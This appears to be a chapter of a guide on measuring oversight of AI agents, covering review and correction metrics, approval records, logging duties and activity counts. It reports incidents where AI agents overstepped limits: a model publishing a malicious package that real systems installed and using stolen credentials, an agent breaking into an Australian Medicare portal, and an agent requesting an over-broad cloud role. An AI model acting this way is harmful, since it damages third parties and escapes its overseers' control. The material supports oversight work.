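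A third case had worse consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional firm's systems. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model found setup instructions that told the firm's employees to install a Python package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the firm's computers to install it.

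Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection were real, but it then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. An agent can't reliably check where its output is going if it is mistaken about whether its environment is real, so the operator needs a control outside the agent, such as a tested block on network access.

The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model obtained credentials from one of them, a security company's scanner, and used them to enter more of that company's systems. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package, but Anthropic learned what had happened only later, when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found break-ins at three organisations. Neither of the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed.

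### Measuring publication review

Six metrics describe the review and what happens afterwards. A correction changes a published item, while a withdrawal removes it or adds a notice not to rely on it.

| Metric | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of outward items reviewed | Published items that someone reviewed first ÷ all published items |
| Hold rate | Items that reviewers stopped or sent back ÷ all items they reviewed |
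| Correction rate | Items corrected within a fixed period ÷ all items published at least that long ago |
| Withdrawal rate | Items withdrawn within a fixed period ÷ all items published at least that long ago |
| Time to correction | Median time from publication to correction or withdrawal |
| Reach before correction | People or systems that received the item before its correction or withdrawal |

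The hold rate needs a separate denominator because held items never went out. If the invented firm's reviewers held 15 items and released 180, the hold rate would be 15 out of 195, or 7.7%. A high hold rate can come from a careless agent or from fussy reviewers, and seeded tests can help tell these apart.

The firm later corrected 9 of its 200 published items.

| Invented figures | Published | Later corrected | Correction rate |
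|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 180 | 4 | 2.2% |
| Not reviewed | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| All | 200 | 9 | 4.5% |

A report on reviewed items would show a correction rate of 2.2%, less than half the 4.5% in the full record. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because review software stores only the items that pass through it. A report based on its data leaves out the other 20 items, which needed more than half of the corrections.

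The table doesn't prove that review prevented errors. Staff may have skipped review for urgent messages, which the agent also had less time to get right. With only twenty unreviewed items, their underlying correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. To measure how much difference review makes, the firm could publish a random selection of low-risk items without review, then check those and a random sample of similar reviewed items equally thoroughly.

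The share reviewed is accurate only if the firm counts every published item. A pull request like the one OpenAI's model opened would not appear in the firm's publishing tools, nor would a package the agent uploaded from an account it had created. If 10 such items had gone out, the firm would have reviewed 180 of 210 items (86%), not 90%. The firm should compare its list with network logs, sent mail and what is publicly visible under its name. Network logs are the most useful of these for finding items published from accounts the firm doesn't know about.

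### Why corrections depend on readers

Once an item is public, its operator often learns of a mistake only when a reader reports it. The correction rate therefore understates the error rate, as the revert rate does for merged code. If the invented firm corrected only a quarter of the errors in its 180 reviewed items, the 4 corrections would mean that 16 items contained errors, or about 9%.

The size of the audience has a large effect. Suppose that each reader independently has a probability *q* of noticing and reporting an error. With *n* readers, the chance that at least one reports it is

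1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Suppose each reader has a 1% chance (*q*, an invented figure) of bringing an error to light. An error in a message to one customer then has a 1% chance of being found, compared with 63% on a web page with 100 readers and over 99% on one with 500. An agent that mostly writes private messages will therefore have a lower correction rate than an equally careful agent that writes popular web pages. The firm should report correction rates separately for each kind of item and check a random sample of private messages itself.

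Searching for errors can reveal many that readers have missed. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, Retraction Watch reports. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The researchers link the rise to AI writing tools, although the audit doesn't establish how each false reference arose. Journals had published these false references, and a count of corrections would have included only the papers that someone had challenged.

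Corrections can also be slow. In May, the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or author. The journal's publisher retracted it on 12 November.

A short median time to correction doesn't necessarily mean that an operator is good at finding errors, because the median covers only errors that someone has found. An operator that fixes obvious mistakes in an hour and never finds the subtle ones will have a median of one hour. Correcting an error quickly may also give too little protection, as happened with the PyPI package. Removing an item doesn't erase what people have learned from it, so the operator should also record later uses, such as the six speedrun submissions that cite OpenAI's closed pull request.

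### Two research papers that their reviewers rejected

Research is especially hard to review before publication because few people may be able to judge a new result. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found reviewers who already knew the questions well. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model receives data unlike the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model credits, plus computing time for experiments. At least one original author then graded each agent's paper on the conference's scale of 1 to 6.

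The papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. But the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. In the second paper, the agent tested a few possible warning signs inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no useful ones existed.

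The agents also had access to AI reviewers. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An operator should therefore choose the reviewers in advance and keep every verdict, including those the agent leaves out of its summary.

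The stricter AI reviewer may not have been a good judge either, because neither paper showed whether the reviewer would accept good work. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a simple program could have caught.

The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents' research fails, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. But blind peer review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, also has weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances,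 so an acceptance means little unless the developer reports how many papers it submitted.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The release therefore covers about 9% of those problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

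Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts had proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them and revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The one-day withdrawal rate was 0.4%, and 2.4% of the manuscripts needed either withdrawal or revision. All three withdrawals came from a single sign error, because two of the manuscripts depended on a construction in the third. An operator should record both the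 number of separate errors and the number of items they affect.

Infobae reports that outside experts found the mistake, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. If OpenAI found them, the early corrections came from checks it was still making on its own work after publication, but if outsiders did, the number of corrections depended on which manuscripts they happened to read first.

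Either way, one day was far too short for readers to check 722 manuscripts, whose summaries alone filled about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The 2.4% is therefore an early count of known problems and can't show how many manuscripts are wrong.

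A Lean check is much stronger evidence than a lack of objections from readers, but it covers only the statement and proof written in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that these match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a mismatch in an earlier OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the Lean check does not verify the written proof.

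Lean also doesn't check whether an argument is new or whether the paper credits the right people. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Stephen Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his work in a paper about packing balls into high-dimensional space. The AI-generated proof relied on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, but presented it as original. A reviewer has to search earlier work to catch this, even when every step of the proof is valid.

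Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. Readers could then have started with the results least likely to contain a logical mistake while OpenAI continued to check the rest. OpenAI plans to keep earlier versions public when it makes corrections, so outsiders can see what changed and calculate how long each correction took.

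OpenAI handled a later result more cautiously. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematics behind particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. But without the proof, outsiders could not check the claim OpenAI had announced. An operator that holds an item for review should also hold the announcement.

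## Approval traceability: linking each action to the permission behind it

Approval traceability means being able to link an action to the person or rule that allowed it, and to exactly what that person or rule allowed. A reviewer deciding whether the agent may email customers needs this link before the email goes out. An investigator may need it months later, when the people involved have forgotten the details.

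Ordinary development records often don't link an agent's action to the permission behind it. The TODO Group, a network of organisations' open-source offices, gives the example of an agent writing a bug fix that passes the build and is merged by a maintainer. Months later, an auditor asks who approved the change, which model wrote it and what instructions the model followed. The version-control system shows who submitted the change and the build server shows which checks passed, but these records may not answer the auditor's questions.

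### The approval record

Suppose a developer at the invented firm approves the agent's fix for the double charges. A complete record of that approval would have seven fields.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Approver | A named payments developer, using her own account |
| Authority | The firm's rule that a payments developer must approve changes to payment code |
| Exact action | Merge one particular version of the repair into the shop's code |
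| What the approver saw | The changed lines, the test results and the agent's description |
| Times | Request at 10:02, answer at 10:19 |
| Decision | Allowed |
| Expiry | Midnight on the same day |

AWS advises operators to log most of these fields, along with any referral of the decision to someone else. It also recommends a time limit on each approval request. If nobody answers in time, the system should normally block the action.

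The approver may also be a program, such as the model behind Claude Code's auto mode. After that model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. One session's log can therefore contain decisions by a model, a person and a written rule, so the approver field has to show which one each decision came from.

The exact action is the hardest field to fill in. A cryptographic hash can identify the approved version of a file, whereas a file name can stay the same when the contents change. The hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents. The same contents always give the same string, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. With the common method SHA-256, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Two files could in theory share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to make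 that happen with SHA-256. If the hash of the merged version matches the one in the approval record, the developer approved that version.

When a firm records approval for a command, it should hash any script the command runs as well as the command's text. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for "python3 setup.py" and then rewrite setup.py before running it.

Vague descriptions of approvals cause similar trouble. Anthropic reports that an agent inside the company, asked to set up read-only access to billing information, tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, but auto mode stopped it. If a person had approved "billing access" and the record contained only those words, the approval would have seemed to cover the more powerful role.

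The firm also needs a copy of what the approver saw, because an agent's summary can differ from the change it describes. AWS recommends saving this material, including the agent's reasoning, before the system notifies the approver.

### Where the chain breaks

An approval is one link in a chain that runs from the support worker's request, through the agent's plan, the approval and the action, to the effect on a customer. Putting the same ticket number in every record makes this chain much easier to follow, but the chain can still break in several places.

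If an agent and three developers share one account, the version-control system shows which account made a change but not who made it. The same problem arises when a coding agent submits work through its user's account. Giving each agent its own account solves this, as long as the agent can't use anyone else's password.

Sub-agents hide who was responsible for an instruction. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts and gives part of its task. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing access systems usually check only the most recent caller and discard the rest of the chain. In the proposed design, a sub-agent's authority is whatever every member of the chain is allowed to do. If *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the sets of unexpired permissions along the chain, then

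effective authority = *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ,

where ∩ means the permissions that the sets have in common.

| Member of the chain (invented) | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Support worker | Read orders, issue refunds, request code changes |
| Main agent | Read orders, request code changes |
| Sub-agent's account | Request code changes, release code to the live shop |
| Effective authority | Request code changes |

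A system that checked only the sub-agent's account would let the sub-agent release code, even though the support worker who started the chain is not permitted to.

Tallam also wants access systems to remember what an agent did earlier in a session. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential customer list and to send emails, but if it reads the list and then sends an email, it could leak the list. In tests of the core program, the rule for combining permissions held in every trial, and each decision took a few millionths of a second. These results support the design's internal logic, but Tallam argues for its main safety properties without formally proving them, and leaves a test of the full system on a live agent benchmark to future work.

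Edits after approval break the link between the approval and the action. For example, a developer may approve one version of a repair, and the agent may then submit another. Comparing hashes of the two versions reveals the change, but it also flags harmless changes such as automatic spacing fixes, so someone has to review the mismatches before treating them as violations. GitHub has a setting that cancels an approval when new changes arrive.

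With self-approval, an action can still be traced to a permission, but there has been no independent check. It is a security failure if an agent uses a borrowed password to approve its own change, but in a very small team, having the person who requested the work approve the result may be the only option. The records need to show both the requester and the approver so that the firm can count such cases.

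### Signed provenance records

A provenance record describes how a piece of software was produced, including the source version and the system that built it. The in-toto format is for signed statements about the steps in that process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a build record should contain and how well the builder should protect it from forgery.

The signer uses a secret key to sign the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder signed it and that nobody has changed it since. A valid signature doesn't show that the contents are true. If the agent can use a developer's secret key, the signature doesn't show that the developer was involved either.

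OpenFab, an experimental open-source project that the TODO Group discussed at a meeting in June, combines provenance records with approvals. It turns a plain-language request into a specification with criteria that a program can check. It then writes or edits the code, runs the checks, and signs a provenance record if they pass. The record stays with the code, so people can verify it offline or after the project moves to another hosting service. OpenFab also keeps the agent's instructions in a versioned file, so an investigator can see which version the agent received.

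People approve changes under an N-of-M rule, where at least N of M named approvers must agree. With a 2-of-3 rule, for example, one developer can't merge a change alone. This protection depends on each key belonging to a different person. Someone with two accounts, or an agent with access to two people's keys, could satisfy the 2-of-3 rule alone.

Running the same prompt twice may give different code, so an auditor can't confirm how an agent wrote something by repeating the process. The TODO Group aims instead to preserve evidence about the finished code and the checks on it. But OpenFab writes both the code and its acceptance criteria, so a signed record could accurately show that a faulty change passed an inadequate check. The TODO Group says organisations still have to work out what such records should contain and how much extra work they would create for developers.

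Signatures also don't stop someone from deleting an entire record. A log can expose deletions by storing the hash of the previous entry in each new one. Removing or editing an old entry then breaks the chain, unless the person recalculates every later hash. Sending the latest hash to an outside party each day makes such a rewrite detectable. These methods can't detect an action that was never logged.

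### Coverage and exact matches

Four metrics describe how well an operator can trace its agent's actions.

| Metric | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Actions linked to an approval ÷ all actions |
| Exact-match rate | Actions that stayed within a valid approval, including the approved file version ÷ all actions |
| Self-approval rate | Individual approvals given by the agent or by the person who requested the work ÷ all individual approvals |
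| Time to reconstruct | Median time that staff need to trace an effect back to its approval |

The first two depend on which records are used to count "all actions". Suppose that in another month, systems outside the agent's control, such as the version-control system and the mail server, record 10,000 actions by the invented firm's agent. The agent's own log contains 9,700 of them. Of the logged actions, 9,400 have an approval, and 9,000 match it exactly.

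| Invented figures | Actions | Share of the agent's log | Share of the outside record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded by outside systems | 10,000 | Not applicable | 100% |
| Also in the agent's log | 9,700 | 100% | 97% |
| Linked to an approval | 9,400 | 97% | 94% |
| Matched the approval exactly | 9,000 | 93% | 90% |

Coverage is 97% when measured from the agent's log and 90% when measured from outside with exact matching. A report based on the log would mention 300 unapproved actions, while the outside record shows 1,000 without a matching approval.

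The problems with those 1,000 actions need different fixes. The agent's log missed 300, and the firm should first find out why, because an agent that gets around a restriction may also get around the logging. Another 300 appeared in the log without an approval, which suggests a gap in the permission system. The other 400 had an approval for something else, such as an earlier version of a file. The outside record can be incomplete too, so the true exact-match rate may be below 90%.

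The self-approval rate should also be calculated only over actions that people decided on individually. Suppose standing permissions allowed 6,300 of the 9,000 matched actions, and people decided on the other 2,700 individually. If the person who requested the work approved 540 of those 2,700, the self-approval rate is 20%. Dividing by all 9,000 matched actions would give 6% and make independent review look more common than it was.

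A firm could measure how long it takes to trace an agent's actions to their approvals by picking 20 actions at random, such as issuing a refund or deleting a file, and timing someone who was not involved as they search for each approval. It should report failed searches separately, because the median time for successful searches leaves them out.

### Standing permissions

A standing permission is a rule that allows a class of actions in advance. AWS considers such rules useful for routine work, but points out that they move human judgement to when someone writes the rule. How much is left to judge later depends on how broad the rule is, from very little if the agent may run only one named test program to everything if it may run any command.

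Many users write very broad permission rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a general tool such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. Anthropic doesn't say whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Either nearly half of active users had written an extremely broad rule, which is almost everyone with a rule, or about a quarter had.

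25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. These figures are from before auto mode became the default, and Anthropic published them to support that change. They also don't measure how much damage the agents could do, since some users may have been working on isolated machines.

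Broad rules make traceability metrics look better. Suppose 5,000 of the invented firm's 9,000 exact matches rest on a rule that allows any Python command. Each of those actions traces to an approval with a known author and date, but any Python command would have matched. Only the other 4,000 actions, or 40% of the 10,000, have an approval that limited what the agent could do. If the firm replaced all its rules with one that allowed everything, the exact-match rate would rise from 90% to 97%, because all 9,700 logged actions would match.

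The firm should therefore report matches under broad rules separately. AWS advises against issuing such rules. It recommends tying each standing permission to a specific command, resource or pattern of inputs, making it easy to revoke, and either excluding higher-risk actions or asking for confirmation again at set intervals.

An investigator also needs to know which permission rules were active when the agent acted. Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, but it leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again when the user changes mode. The file alone therefore can't show whether a rule allowed a particular action.

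### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model struggled to get the information and went beyond what the site made public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to.

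Most of the dates below come from documents released to the Australian parliament in November. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, from Information Age, gives them in Australian eastern time. It was 18 June in the United States when the access took place.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
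| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 pm | The agency takes the portal offline after confirming the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

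OpenAI found the incident while reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. It had evidently kept enough data to reconstruct the agent's actions, but had not recognised the unauthorised access when it happened. The company notified the agency 29 days after documenting the incident. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned to share partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). An operator should separately measure the time taken to detect an incident, reconstruct it and notify those affected, because each delay has a different cause.

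The email went to an address where the public can report security problems, and nobody at the agency read it for about a day and a half. Both the email and a ministerial briefing on 18 September said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, which the email gave as OpenAI's finding. Later that month, according to A News, OpenAI said the model had accessed internal files and credentials, although the company still had no evidence of access to individual patients' records. A first reconstruction can be wrong, so an operator should date each version and send any correction to everyone who received the earlier one.

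Outside records didn't expose this breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed it. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. An operator can't rely on the organisations its agent affects to notice what the agent did.

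Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That is far quicker than 83 days, but one case can't show how many incidents the alarm misses.

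### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. It places duties on the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. An operator is usually a deployer, and may also be the provider if it built the agent. The invented firm's repair agent would probably not count as high-risk.

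| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people with authority to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

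The rows for Articles 14 and 19 describe the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave businesses more time to meet the high-risk requirements (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

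artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't generally require a link from each action to the permission behind it, so a log could comply without containing any approval records. But logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, must identify the people who verified the results, and Article 14 normally requires at least two people to verify them separately.

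Deployers still have to be able to show that their oversight is real. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not enough. It looks for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the event that triggers intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. An approval record like the invented firm's would supply the reviewer's name and authority.

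Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities (European Commission, *Article 26*). Australia has no such rule for AI-related security incidents but is considering one. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a general security design called zero-trust architecture, which requires every request to satisfy a policy, even when it comes from a program on an internal network. Tallam's proposal extends this principle to each step an agent takes on behalf of a chain of people and programs.

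### The cost and privacy of full logging

Logging everything gives an investigator the best chance of reconstructing an event, but searching the logs can be very expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for possible incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors. That review covers far more than the Medicare case, and few operators have nearly as much data. But an operator that relies on searching its logs after an incident may spend a lot and still learn of the harm late.

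Approval records are much smaller than full transcripts. If each took up 2 kilobytes, the records for the invented firm's 10,000 monthly actions would total 20 megabytes. Investigators could also use them to narrow a search by starting with actions that had no matching approval.

Full logs create privacy risks. They can contain customers' orders, passwords and private messages, and anyone who breaks into the log gets all of them. Approval times also let a manager monitor how quickly each employee works. Storing a hash in place of a customer's details gives limited protection, because someone can, for example, hash every possible phone number and look for a match. The firm should remove passwords before storage, restrict access to the full contents, and log each time someone opens them.

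Deleting logs early protects privacy but can destroy evidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If it had kept logs for only six months, the minimum in the EU's rules, it could not have examined roughly the first five months of that period. A firm could keep approval records for several years, subject to data protection law, and delete most full transcripts sooner. An investigator could still use the hashes in the approval records to check whether a file recovered from elsewhere, such as a backup, was the approved version.

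## Activity counts, and what happens when a metric becomes a target

The logs a firm uses to trace its agent's actions also provide activity counts at almost no extra cost. These counts measure how much an agent and its users do, not the results. One of the most common is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, which companies usually pay for.

| Count | What it can show | What else can change it |
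|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | What the agent costs | Long files, or an agent stuck in a loop |
| Changes submitted | How much work is on its way to reviewers | Splitting one change into several |
| Running time | How long the agent works before it stops | A faster model, or a slow server |
| Interruptions | How often people step in | Harder tasks, or more attentive users |
| Active users | How many people have tried the agent | The definition of "active" |
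| Hours that users say they saved | Whether users think the agent helps | Poor guesses, or a change in the work they choose to do |

The definition of an active user can be very loose. Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts anyone who has taken at least one intentional action in the past 28 days, according to *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026). Young also cites data from ActivTrak, a workforce-monitoring company, in which 57% of AI users spent under 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or less than 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. A count of active users doesn't distinguish these people from users of Claude Code, who average 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

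### Longer runs, fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so an operator can learn something about the most ambitious uses from the increase, but almost nothing about ordinary ones.

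The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. A manager who scored the agent by turn length would have seen its score fall even if the agent was just as good. Turns also get shorter when the model is faster and longer when tasks are harder. Anthropic argues that the earlier rise in turn length was too smooth to come from new models alone, and that users' growing trust probably contributed.

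The study also compared users with different amounts of experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation for both the approval and interruption figures is that new users approve each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. Someone who saw only the approval figures might conclude that people stop supervising the agent once they are used to it. Someone who saw only the interruption figures might conclude that the agent gets worse, or that people trust it less.

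Interruptions don't always mean the agent made a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

The two trends are consistent with good supervision but don't prove it. The experience data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the February study averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from others from the start, and they may do harder work. Like the 97% approval rate for permission prompts, the interruption rate also doesn't show what share of harmful actions people stop.

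Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in its own product. Many customers build their own agents on its models, and it has no reliable way to link their requests into sessions, so it had Claude classify 998,481 individual tool calls. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. But Anthropic couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, or whether someone reviewed the agent's work later. Privacy limits also kept its staff from reading the data. In the checks it could make, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore probably too high as a measure of supervision during the work, and it excludes any later review.

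An operator can see more of its own agent's work than Anthropic can. The operator can link each session to the resulting code change and find out whether sessions with automatic approval lead to more faulty merges.

### Twice as many changes at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

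| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automatic AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Monthly spending on Claude Code per developer | $42 (July 2025) | $856 (April 2026) |

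Developers submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, or 2.31 times as many by the company's own measure. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. A dashboard with only these figures would show a clear success.

However, human review had become much thinner. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, which at the higher volume means about nine times as many unreviewed pull requests. The merge rates before and after therefore reflect different levels of review. A steady revert rate is also less reassuring when a smaller share of the code is reviewed.

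Spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026. This figure excludes the cost of engineers' and reviewers' time.

He and colleagues checked whether developers had raised their output only to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk it. Output barely changed when the target was announced to everyone, which is when pressure from management should have raised it. It rose instead as each developer started using AI and gained experience with it. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, but the data don't distinguish fixes to old faults from fixes to faults that AI had introduced.

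These checks make gaming unlikely, but He and colleagues stress that none of them measures what the extra code achieved. The size of AI's contribution is also uncertain. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so the effect is probably smaller at other firms.

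### From code written to software used

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. Among developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the estimated extra work shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product.

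| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A supplier could advertise a 180% increase in coding activity (commits) while releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks in the work people still have to do, which includes reviewing code, combining it with other work and deciding whether to release it. More code can't fully replace that effort.

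Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25. A simplified version with a single stage shows how strong a limit this is. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort that follows, both starting at 1 and with equal weight. Then

output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by about 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output.

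More releases don't guarantee more use. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a software download site. Releases of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

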